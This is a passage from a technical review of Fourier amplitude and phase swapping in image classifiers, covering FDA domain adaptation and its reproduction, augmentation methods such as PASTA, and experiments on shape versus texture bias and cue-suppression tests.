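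Replacing all the features at the chosen site with the donor's is a simple control that catches many false nulls of this kind. If the full replacement does not change the prediction, no partial exchange at that site can be expected to. The tester should also count how many features the partial exchange changed.

Some researchers use "phase" in yet another sense, to mean the position of a wave within the response of a small local filter. *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) shows that rectifiers such as the ReLU act as filters on this phase in a network's first layer. In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, Guth, Zarka and Mallat argue that removing this phase helps deep networks separate classes. Their account and Yıldırım's can both be true because they concern different quantities, so a claim that networks "rely on phase" is unclear unless the author defines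 the term.

### The 14 per cent figure for raw pixels

When the swap was run inside PRISM2D and GFNet, predictions followed the image that supplied the phase about five times as often as when it was run on raw pixels, where the rate was 14 per cent. Yıldırım concludes that the networks create the phase code rather than carry it over from the pixels.

The pixel hybrids may have been too unfamiliar for the networks to classify, and Yıldırım gives no amplitude-following or "neither" rate for them that could rule this out. The only "neither" rate in the text is 48 per cent, for ResNet-50's first block. Yıldırım describes that point as off-manifold, meaning that the features are unlike those that real photographs produce, and pixel hybrids could fail for the same reason.

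It is also hard to compare pixels fairly with late layers, because errors caused by an unnatural pixel hybrid can grow through the whole network, while a hybrid made in the last block passes through almost no further layers. PRISM2D's 76 per cent at layer 2 counts against this explanation, since eight of its ten layers still follow. But PRISM2D's exchange keeps every angle at its own place in the image, which is a milder change than exchanging the Fourier phases of a whole photograph. GFNet's spatial-spectral exchange, the closest match to the pixel test, reached 72 per cent.

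Yıldırım's low pixel figure may also be specific to small networks, since strong classifiers can evidently make more use of pixel phases. In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) exchanged phases between 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested more than 150 models. The more accurate a model was on ordinary photographs, the more often it assigned the image to the class of the photograph that supplied the phase, although the best models reached only about half the human score.

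### From the full spectrum to a small window

Yıldırım's study is a single-author preprint, and Yıldırım trained PRISM2D and GFNet only once each, from one random seed. The two larger models were trained on ten times as many classes, so differences between the networks may come from their training data as well as their architecture. Yıldırım acknowledges this mismatch and notes that the trends within each network do not depend on it.

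The main limit for a user of FDA is that Yıldırım exchanged signs, angles or the full phase spectrum, but never a small block of low-frequency amplitudes. Such a block would also cover a much larger share of the spectrum inside a network than in a photograph. PRISM2D and ViT-B/16 represent a 224-pixel photograph as a 14 × 14 grid, whose highest frequency is 7 cycles per image. A window with a half-width of 2 cycles covers 25 of the grid's 196 coefficients in each channel, or 13 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent of the photograph's coefficients.

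Low frequencies in the features may not correspond to low frequencies in the picture. Suppose one channel responds to fur. It will be active over the whole body of a cat and inactive elsewhere, forming a broad, smooth patch on the feature grid. Swapping the channel's low-frequency amplitudes could then weaken its fur signal, even though a small-window swap on the photograph would leave the hairs untouched. A tester therefore has to check what the channels respond to before describing an effect inside the network in terms of image frequencies.

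### Altering feature amplitudes to improve generalisation

Other researchers had already altered the spectra of hidden features, but to make networks cope with new kinds of picture. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Fourier Style Calibration for Domain Generalization*, moved the feature amplitudes of each test image towards the training-set average and kept its phases:

$$A_{\text{new}}=\tau\,A_{\text{average}}+(1-\tau)\,A_{\text{test}}$$

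The experiment used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. A ResNet-18 was trained with this blending on three kinds of picture and tested on the fourth, with each kind left out in turn. Average accuracy was 80.88 per cent without the blending at test time and 84.41 per cent with it. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 69.33 to 77.45 per cent, while accuracy on photographs fell by about half a point. Also mixing amplitudes between training images raised the average to 86.73 per cent, compared with 80.28 per cent for ordinary training.

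Blending worked best with *τ* = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger blending removes amplitude information that helps identify the class. Blending also worked best after the second of the network's four residual blocks and worse after the third and fourth. This fits the DC result for ResNet-50, because blending amplitudes just before pooling makes the channel means of all images more similar. The average also has to come from real features, because accuracy fell to 75.60 per cent when a random pattern replaced it.

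In *ALOFT*, Guo, Wang and colleagues added noise to the low frequencies of GFNet's features during training, scaled to how much each coefficient varied between images. Accuracy on PACS rose from 87.76 to 91.58 per cent when they did this in all four stages of the network, and to between 89.15 and 89.34 per cent when they did it in only one. With noise of a fixed size, accuracy fell to 38.00 per cent. They say low frequencies carry local texture, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues say about images. The results cannot show which amplitudes matter, because *ALOFT*'s equations add the noise to the whole complex coefficient, which changes its phase as well.

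*Rethinking Feature Perturbation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2026) presents a method with the same goal that shifts the phases of features and preserves their amplitudes. Applying the same shifts to every channel also preserves the relations between channels that style-transfer programs use to measure style. Some methods vary amplitude and others vary phase, which is a reason not to infer from better generalisation alone that the altered component was irrelevant to the class.

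## What training on swapped images does to robustness

Researchers swap amplitudes between images more often to train networks than to test them, and they usually describe the result as better robustness, a term that covers several abilities. Domain adaptation aims for accuracy on a known new domain, such as real streets, from which the developer already has unlabelled images. Domain generalisation aims for accuracy on domains from which the developer has no training images. Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, fog or compression, and adversarial robustness is accuracy on images with small pixel changes calculated to cause an error. A method can improve one of these abilities without changing the others.

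Yang and Soatto designed FDA for adapting to a new domain that is known in advance. They did not test it on unseen domains or corrupted images, so any claim that FDA makes networks robust to either needs other evidence.

### From game images to real streets

Yang and Soatto trained networks on 24,966 labelled images from the game GTA5 and tested them on 500 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of real driving scenes. They took the amplitudes from another 2,975 Cityscapes photographs, which were unlabelled. The network, DeepLabV2 with a ResNet-101 backbone, assigned every pixel to one of 19 classes. With the swap alone, at β = 0.09, it reached an mIoU of 44.64 on a scale from 0 to 100. CyCADA, an earlier method that restyles the game images, had reached 42.7.

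FDA's best score, 50.45, also depends on steps that do not involve Fourier amplitudes. An entropy loss penalises the network for uncertain predictions on the unlabelled photographs. FDA also averages the predictions of three networks, each trained with a different β. For self-training, it then uses the more confident averaged predictions as labels for the photographs and trains the networks again.

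A student team repeated the experiment with the released code. Issar, Mali and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility of "FDA: Fourier Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation"*, give scores both for the last saved version of each network and for the version with the highest mIoU:

| Training | Yang and Soatto | Issar and colleagues, final version | Issar and colleagues, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
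| Swap alone, β = 0.09 | 44.64 | 42.62 | 42.62 |
| Swap and entropy loss, β = 0.01 | 44.61 | 42.71 | 44.36 |
| Swap and entropy loss, β = 0.05 | 44.60 | 40.98 | 41.79 |
| Swap and entropy loss, β = 0.09 | 45.01 | 41.35 | 42.84 |
| Average of the three networks | 46.77 | 44.41 | 45.89 |
| Average after one round of self-training | 48.14 | 45.38 | 47.97 |
| Average after two rounds of self-training | 50.45 | 46.14 | 47.42 |

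In the original results, the entropy loss added 0.37 points at β = 0.09, averaging added 1.76 to the best single network, and two rounds of self-training added 3.68. Self-training uses the photographs themselves, with their own amplitudes and phases, so its gain isn't evidence about amplitude.

The reproduction ended at 46.14, 4.31 points below the published score. The best version scored 47.42, but choosing a version by its mIoU requires labelled photographs of real streets, which the developer does not have in this task. With the swap alone, Issar and colleagues scored 42.62, level with CyCADA. They suggest that unknown random seeds and interruptions to training caused the differences from the original results. Before self-training, the two teams' scores for single networks differ by up to 3.7 points, almost twice the margin by which the swap beat CyCADA in the original paper.

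Rare classes account for part of the difference. The original network scored 16.87 on trains, while the version of the reproduction that Issar and colleagues analysed class by class scored 0.12. This gap alone lowers the reproduction's 19-class average by 0.88 points.

Yang and Soatto concluded that β makes little difference, since their first three scores were within half a point of each other. In the reproduction, the corresponding scores span 1.7 points. After two rounds of self-training, the smallest window gave the best single network in both studies (48.77 and 45.90) and the largest gave the worst (47.03 and 43.61). Yang and Soatto suggest that a larger window makes the training images more varied, which helps at first, but that its distortions hurt performance once self-training has brought the training set closer to real photographs.

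Issar and colleagues did not repeat the tests on SYNTHIA, a second collection of synthetic street scenes, because they had trouble matching its labels to those of Cityscapes and ran out of computing time. In the original paper, FDA averaged 52.5 on SYNTHIA over 13 classes, compared with 51.4 for BDL, the next best method. FDA did much worse than BDL on vegetation (61.7 against 79.2) and pavements (35.0 against 46.7), but made up for this on traffic signs and motorcycles. A developer who cares about where the road ends might prefer BDL despite its lower average.

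Later work has surpassed FDA's score of 50.45. *Spectral Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* presents SUDA, which learns which frequency components to strengthen and scored 51.6 after three rounds of training, compared with 50.5 for FDA. After one round the scores were 48.8 and 46.8, so the extra rounds narrowed the gap. Some newer networks do better without adaptation. *PASTA*, by Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues, lists a score of 53.01 for HRDA, a transformer-based segmentation network, after training on game images alone. With the paper's own method, which also uses no real photographs, HRDA reached 57.21. The paper labels both as Cityscapes scores, although the same table's figures for an older network are averages over three datasets.

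### How much the swap itself contributes

Yang and Soatto's comparison of training steps leaves out the same network trained on unaltered game images, so it shows how the swap compares with CyCADA but not how much it improves on training without the swap. Issar and colleagues did not train that baseline either.

The nearest substitute is an experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues with a different network, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone. They trained it on game images and averaged its mIoU over Cityscapes and two other collections of real street scenes. The network scored 26.99 when trained on unaltered images and 33.04 when trained with FDA, a gain of 6.05 points without self-training. That gain probably understates what FDA can do, because they used only six real photographs of streets in different weather as donors.

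The brain scans of Zakazov and colleagues provide a more direct estimate because the networks stayed fixed, so any gain comes from the altered scans. Over the six pairs of scanners, the mean score was 0.60 without a swap and 0.65 with a plain swap, without averaging over donors or selecting similar ones.

The plain swap helped on three pairs and hurt on the other three. On the pair with the worst mismatch, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.40. On the two pairs with the smallest mismatch, it fell from 0.84 to 0.82 and from 0.87 to 0.84. When two machines already produce similar scans, there is little style to correct, so the harm from artefacts outweighs the benefit of the correction. These results somewhat overstate the swap's benefit, because choosing the best β required labelled scans from the unfamiliar machines.

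### Unseen domains

For an unseen domain, no photograph from the test domain can act as a donor. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, therefore mixed amplitudes among the training images and kept each source's phases:

$$A_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{source}}+\lambda\,A_{\text{donor}}$$

A larger *λ* gives the donor image's amplitude more weight, and *λ* = 1 is a full amplitude swap. The network was also trained to give the same prediction for an image before and after mixing, and a slowly updated copy of the network provided the targets.

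Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, leaving each kind of picture out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing kind was 87.10 per cent, and it rose to 87.97 per cent when they replaced the mixing with their own way of altering amplitudes. Both figures include the consistency training, so neither isolates the effect of amplitude. They are also hard to compare with other published scores because, as *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out, Xu and colleagues divided the data slightly differently from DomainBed, a standard benchmark for this task.

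The experiment with street scenes separates the alterations better, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied each one to the same network and the same game images:

| Alteration to the game images | Mean mIoU on three real collections |
|---|---|
| None | 26.99 |
| One random factor for all amplitudes | 30.70 |
| FDA with six real donors | 33.04 |
| Full amplitude swap between game images | 37.52 |
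| Amplitude mixing between game images | 39.70 |
| PASTA | 41.90 |

Multiplying all amplitudes by the same factor multiplies every pixel by that factor, because the Fourier transform is linear. This changes only brightness and contrast, and can be done without a Fourier transform. It still added 3.71 points, more than half of what FDA added.

Swapping or mixing amplitudes among game images worked better than FDA, even though FDA took its amplitudes from real streets. A donor can therefore improve accuracy on the test domain without coming from that domain or even resembling it. Why the other two methods did better is unclear from this comparison, because they had thousands of donors and changed the whole spectrum, while FDA had only six donors and changed only low frequencies.

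PASTA uses no donor. It multiplies each amplitude by its own random factor *ε*, which varies more at higher frequencies. With the settings that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used,

$$A_{\text{new}}=\varepsilon A,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma=(3r)^2+0.25$$

where *r* is 0 at the DC term and 1 at the highest frequency. The standard deviation *σ* is 0.34 at a tenth of the highest frequency, 2.5 at half and 9.25 at the top. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose this pattern because they had measured less variation in the high-frequency amplitudes of game images than in those of photographs. A game's road surface, for example, may lack the fine irregularities of real asphalt.

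PASTA's formula implies that the method changes phases, although the paper describes them as untouched. When *σ* is 9.25, nearly half of the random factors are negative, and a negative factor shifts a wave's phase by half a turn. PASTA thus scrambles much of the finest detail as well as changing its strength, so its gain is not evidence about amplitude alone.

Varying all frequencies equally, with *σ* = 0.25 throughout, gave a score 3.89 points lower than the usual settings. Varying low frequencies more than high ones gave a mean mIoU of only 8.90, compared with 27.42 for the same network trained on unaltered images at full resolution. Large random factors on the strongest waves would severely distort the brightness and coarse layout of every training image, and a network trained on such images would do badly whatever it otherwise relied on. The low score therefore does not prove that the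 network needs low-frequency amplitudes.

Common image edits do about as well as PASTA in some tests. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained networks to detect cars in game images and tested them on Cityscapes. With a ResNet-50 backbone, average precision rose from 39.4 to 56.3 with PASTA and to 52.8 with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits. With a larger ResNet-101 backbone, RandAugment reached 57.2, PASTA 55.2, and the two together 59.9. One would expect such different methods to produce similar gains if varied training images are what matters.

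Two methods combine amplitude mixing with pixel mixing, which blends the images themselves. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) introduces Frequency-Pixel Connect and reports consistent improvements on several real-world datasets. One limitation the paper lists is that the results depend on tuning two mixing ratios. If a developer tunes them on labelled images from the test domain, that domain is no longer unseen. *D-GAP* (2025) guides the amplitude mixing with gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to its input. It adds pixel mixing because amplitude mixing alone can blur images and leave artefacts.

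Pixel mixing also changes phases, because blending two images adds their complex Fourier coefficients. Each new phase lies between the two originals or, if the coefficients point in opposite directions, matches the phase of whichever contributes more to the blend. An improvement from Frequency-Pixel Connect or *D-GAP* may be useful in practice, but it does not show that amplitude caused the original model's errors.

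On eye scans, amplitude mixing did almost no better than a strong alternative. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization with Fourier Transform and Soft Thresholding*, trained networks to outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the optic cup, a hollow inside it. The training images came from three clinical sources and the test images from a fourth. Mean overlap with the correct outline of the cup was 82.80 per cent with amplitude mixing and 82.61 per cent with DoFE, a method that stores knowledge about each training domain. For the disc, the figures were 92.29 and 92.23 per cent.

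In both tasks, amplitude mixing's whole advantage over DoFE came from a single source, and it did slightly worse on the other three. Pan and colleagues saw shadows from the donor in the mixed images. Removing weak donor amplitudes before mixing reduced the shadows and raised the averages to 82.88 and 92.34 per cent. They give no score for a network trained without either method, so the benefit of mixing over ordinary training is unknown.

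### Corruptions and adversarial changes

Chen and colleagues proposed Amplitude-Phase Recombination as both a training method and an explanation of what networks rely on. The method replaces an image's amplitudes with those of another image, or of an altered copy of the same image, while keeping its phases and label. The version that uses another image is the full swap that scored 37.52 on street scenes. They argue that this training forces a network to use phase, which should make it more robust to common corruptions because these change high-frequency amplitudes a lot and phases very little.

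The argument works better for some corruptions than for others. Gaussian blur multiplies every Fourier coefficient by a positive number, so it lowers amplitudes and leaves phases unchanged, apart from effects at the border. Noise adds a random number to each coefficient. If a weak wave has a coefficient of 4 and the noise adds −6, the result is −2, which has half the amplitude and the opposite phase. High frequencies are weak in photographs, so strong noise randomises many of their phases, and relying on those phases would not protect a network from the noise.

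In *HybridAugment++*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) combined an augmentation that makes networks depend less on high frequencies with one that makes them depend less on amplitude. They report matching or exceeding the best earlier results on corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet and on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, with high accuracy on unaltered images. Because the method uses both augmentations, its overall results do not show which one helped.

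PASTA, Amplitude-Phase Recombination and HybridAugment++ all alter high frequencies, which FDA leaves unchanged at its usual window sizes. Their results are therefore poor evidence that swapping a small window protects against noise or adversarial changes.

Among recent work, the largest reported gains come from a training schedule modelled on human development. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, began training with blurred, nearly colourless images that imitate a newborn's sight and gradually improved them to imitate an adult's. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they computed each image's Fourier transform and deleted every wave whose amplitude was below a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated child grew. Deleting a wave removes its phase as well as its amplitude, whereas an FDA swap keeps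 the phase.

The tests covered 16 kinds of degraded image. At high severity, a developmental network with balanced settings was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on problems such as compression. Under the strongest version of projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for ordinary training. Networks trained on adversarial images did well against attacks related to their training, but did worse than the developmental network on added random noise.

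The balanced settings lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes. Milder settings raised it from 62.99 to 65.03 per cent, so the effect depends on how severely the early images are degraded. Street-scene papers often don't report this loss. Yang and Soatto, for example, tested their adapted networks only on real photographs, not on new game images.

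### Whether reliance on shape explains the gains

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on stylised photographs had more shape bias and resisted corruptions better. Many researchers concluded that the shape bias caused the robustness, but stylising a photograph also changes its colours, contrast and fine detail at random. That variety could improve robustness directly, with the shape bias as a side effect.

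Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested this in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021) by raising shape bias in a different way. They trained networks on edge maps, which are line drawings that an edge detector makes from photographs. Edge maps keep the shapes and contain almost no texture, but do not vary in style. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 20 ImageNet classes. Those that started on altered images then trained on ordinary photographs as well. All reached about 87 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs. The table gives their answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and their mean accuracy over 15 corruptions at five severities.

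| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

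Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22 to 75 per cent, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 2.7 points. The most robust network was trained on stylised edge maps blended with photographs, and its shape bias was only 63 per cent. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles produce the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

The comparison counts shape answers, and the edge-map network gives more of them than the stylised one, 46 to 34. By the usual ratio, the stylised network has the higher shape bias. The conclusion still holds with that ratio, because the networks trained on stylised photographs, with and without edge maps first, have almost the same ratio but differ by six points in accuracy on corrupted images.

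Mummadi and colleagues also took styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, and this worked nearly as well. Similarly, in the street-scene results, exchanging amplitudes among game images helped on real photographs. In both cases, recombining properties already in the training set added enough variety to improve accuracy on other kinds of images.

Whether shape helps also depends on the corruption. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained two ResNet-50 networks on 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects. They replaced about half the training images with edge maps or similar outlines for one network, to favour shape, and with images cut into squares that were then shuffled for the other, which keeps texture but destroys overall shape.

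Over 15 corruptions, the shape-trained network averaged 45.6 per cent and the texture-trained one 41.3 per cent. The shape-trained network was much better in noise, snow and fog, but the texture-trained one was better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image. On zoom blur, the texture-trained network scored 50.8 per cent and the shape-trained one 44.2 per cent. Qiu and colleagues point out that blur and bending disturb outlines more than texture, which makes shape the less reliable cue.

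Whether shape or texture is the more robust cue also depends on the objects being classified. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained networks on either outlines or shuffled squares and tested them on corrupted images prepared in the same way. For man-made objects, accuracy was 34 per cent from outlines and 19 per cent from shuffled squares. For animals, it was 25 per cent from outlines and 28 per cent from shuffled squares. A cup's outline is closely tied to its use, while a cat's outline changes with every pose and its fur does not. A test set full of animals could therefore make texture look more robust, and one full of furniture could make shape look more robust.

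Lu and colleagues found that, on ecoset, the balanced schedule increased shape bias from 0.34 to 0.83 and also improved robustness to degraded and adversarial images. Training with only the contrast threshold gave a shape bias of 0.73, while training with only the blur gave 0.41. The contrast threshold also contributed most to robustness. Blur and colour changes helped against some kinds of blur and against compression but did little against noise or weather.

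Their study is consistent with Mummadi and colleagues'. The contrast threshold removes weak waves, many of them fine detail, from thousands of training images. This could make a network depend less on both texture and the fine detail that noise disturbs. Shape bias and robustness would then both rise, even if neither caused the other. Training on edge maps separates the two effects because it removes texture without preparing the network for degraded photographs.

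Lu and colleagues' best evidence against a simple effect of variety is a control in which they presented the same blur, contrast and colour levels in random order. The network's shape bias was lower than with the natural order, so the order of training matters for shape bias. Checking whether order affects robustness to the same degree would be a good test of the link between shape bias and robustness, because the two schedules contain equally varied images.

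### Why a training gain does not reveal what the original network used

A network can improve after training on images with other amplitudes or textures without having relied on either before.

Suppose a classifier recognises cars only by their outlines, and learned to do so from sunny photographs, where outlines have strong contrast. It fails in fog because the outlines are too faint. Training it on images given the Fourier amplitudes of foggy photographs teaches it to recognise faint outlines, so its accuracy in fog rises. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores from before and after this training might conclude that the classifier had originally relied on texture, although it used shape both times.

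This kind of explanation applies whenever an alteration brings the training images closer to the test images. Qiu and colleagues consider it possible that, in their own results, blurred photographs resemble the texture-trained network's shuffled images more than they resemble edge maps. PASTA adds variation to high frequencies because real photographs vary more there than game images do. FDA brings the colour and lighting of the training images closer to those of the test images when its donors come from the test domain.

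Variety in the training images can also help even when the altered images are no closer to the test images. When brightness, contrast and detail vary more, a network has fewer accidental regularities to learn, whichever cues it uses. The gains from plain brightness changes and RandAugment fit this explanation. Neither targets the amplitude spectrum or removes texture, yet each produced a good part of the gain from the Fourier methods.

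A large gain in robustness may involve little new learning. Mummadi and colleagues kept the filters of a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, which set how strongly each feature counts. Retraining these on images with Gaussian blur raised accuracy on such images from 42.96 to 77.3 per cent. The network had already learned features that survive blur, but they carried too little weight. This result is consistent with overreliance on texture, but equally with a network whose features, including those for shape, were weighted wrongly for blurred images.

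A more specific objection to FDA is that a small-window swap leaves fine texture in place, so fur still predicts "cat" in every swapped training image, and training does not discourage the network from using it. Random donors do make low-frequency amplitudes less useful for predicting the class. If reliance on those amplitudes were the main problem, random donors should help more than donors from the same class, which partly preserve the link between amplitude and class. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite with photographs of office objects, although the stronger artefacts from random donors may have hidden a benefit.

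A training study can test these explanations with extra networks: one trained on ordinary brightness and colour changes, one on same-class donors, one on random donors, and one on changes of equal energy unrelated to any donor. Each needs the same number of altered images and several random seeds. In the street-scene experiments of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.14 to 0.89 points, so a single run cannot show whether a half-point difference is real. If random donors help no more than ordinary colour changes do, the gain is no reason to suspect that the original network relied on amplitude. If they help much more, the next step is to measure the original network's donor-following rate, because the training result does not measure it.

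## How to check the result against other tests

Even a well-controlled swap test changes only the amplitudes inside its window. A model may withstand the swap and still depend on texture such as fur, or fail because it depends on colour, lighting or the contrast of an outline. Tests that alter other properties of the picture can help narrow down which of these the model relies on. They should use the same trained weights and, where possible, the same source images and grouping of classes, because results may otherwise differ only because of the setup.

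| Test | What the tester does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Combines the shape of one class with the texture of another | Which cue the answer follows when the two disagree |
| Feature suppression | Weakens shape, texture or colour in an ordinary photograph | How much accuracy the model loses without that cue |
| Low-pass or high-pass filtering | Deletes all waves above or below a cutoff, phases included | Whether the remaining frequencies are enough for the trained model |
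| Fourier sensitivity | Computes how the model's error responds to tiny changes at each frequency | Where in the spectrum small changes matter most |
| High-frequency transplant | Adds a donor's fine detail to another picture | Whether that detail is enough to produce the donor's label |

### Cue conflict

In the cue-conflict experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by 0.2 seconds of visual noise to limit further processing. Participants, who had been told that no answer was right or wrong, then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, did so 42.9 per cent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Geirhos and colleagues add that many of the images seemed hard for both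 people and networks to recognise.

These scores depend heavily on how the images are laid out. Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, including the background, while the shape fills only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, edited the same images and tested one ResNet-50 without changing its weights. The last two columns below show shares of all images, calculated by multiplying their percentages.

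| Change to the images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

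A white background removes texture but also makes the object's outline stand out. The landscape row helps to separate these effects because its background is not blank. Shape bias still rose to 55.2 per cent there, so much of the original texture preference came from the texture around the object. Shrinking the object favours shape further, because halving its width halves the length of its outline but quarters its textured area.

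Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise even when a network recognises both shapes and textures less often. In the last step in the table, it rose from 87.7 to 89.1 per cent while shape answers fell by 12 points, because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

Geirhos and colleagues had also confined the texture to the object, by filling silhouettes with it, and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which style transfer keeps but a filled silhouette lacks. They also trained small networks on simple shapes, patterns and coloured circles. These networks favoured whichever feature covered more pixels, and the preference reversed when the features swapped sizes. A shape bias therefore depends on both the network and the images, so two networks can be compared only on the same set of images.

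In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also object to the textured backgrounds. They add that the texture images contain colour and local shapes as well as texture, so a "texture" answer may rest on any of the three. They also point out that the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. Repeating the experiment with written labels would show how much the icons mattered.

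Their broader objection is that preferring one cue when two conflict does not show that a network depends on that cue. A network may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because the skin covers so much of the image, yet still recognise an ordinary cat perfectly well when its fur is smoothed away.

### Variation between training runs

Some differences in cue-conflict scores come from chance in training. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues compared ordinary training of a ResNet-50 with seven methods meant to reduce texture bias, training ten networks with each. They tested the networks on cue-conflict images, silhouettes, edge drawings and other sets. Scores varied between runs, and also between neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions of a network) in the same run, even after the network had apparently finished learning.

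The rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter more than the method. With ordinary training, Kalischek and colleagues found that accuracy on edge drawings averaged 22.6 per cent when they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on validation photographs, and 32.6 per cent when they chose the checkpoint that did best on the edge drawings themselves. On cue-conflict images, the figures were 22.2 and 26.4 per cent. A tester who trains networks for a comparison should fix the rule before seeing any test results.

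Kalischek and colleagues then applied two standard significance tests. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance, and the Nemenyi test compares the methods in pairs. When they left out datasets made the same way as any method's training images, none of the seven methods was significantly better than ordinary training. They warn that this does not prove the methods are equal.

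The result is also easy to misread, because the tests assess whether a method has an advantage across all the datasets. Training on stylised images raised accuracy on edge drawings from 22.6 to 58.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and on cue-conflict images from 22.2 to 53.7 per cent. But these networks came last on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Their average rank was therefore unremarkable, although the training had clearly changed how they responded to edges and conflicting cues. For a question about one cue, the relevant comparison is the score on the test for that cue over several trained copies.

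### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured a model's dependence on a cue directly, by weakening that cue in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They suppressed shape by cutting the image into square tiles and shuffling them. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid has tiles about 75 pixels wide and breaks up the global shape, while a 6 × 6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide and breaks up local shape too. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only where their colours are similar, so it smooths surfaces and keeps most strong edges. They suppressed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

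Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. Each person saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second, then clicked a written category name or a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
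|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

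The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice the share of its accuracy without local shape, so the architecture alone does not determine this dependence. But EfficientNet was as vulnerable as the basic ResNet-50. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

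The comparison between texture and shape is uneven because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations with two measures of texture and two of structure, each relative to the original image. The texture measures are local variance, which is how much brightness varies within small neighbourhoods, and high-frequency energy, which is the strength of the fine waves. The structure measures compare edges and brightness gradients before and after the change.

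| Alteration | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Shuffling, 6 × 6 tiles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

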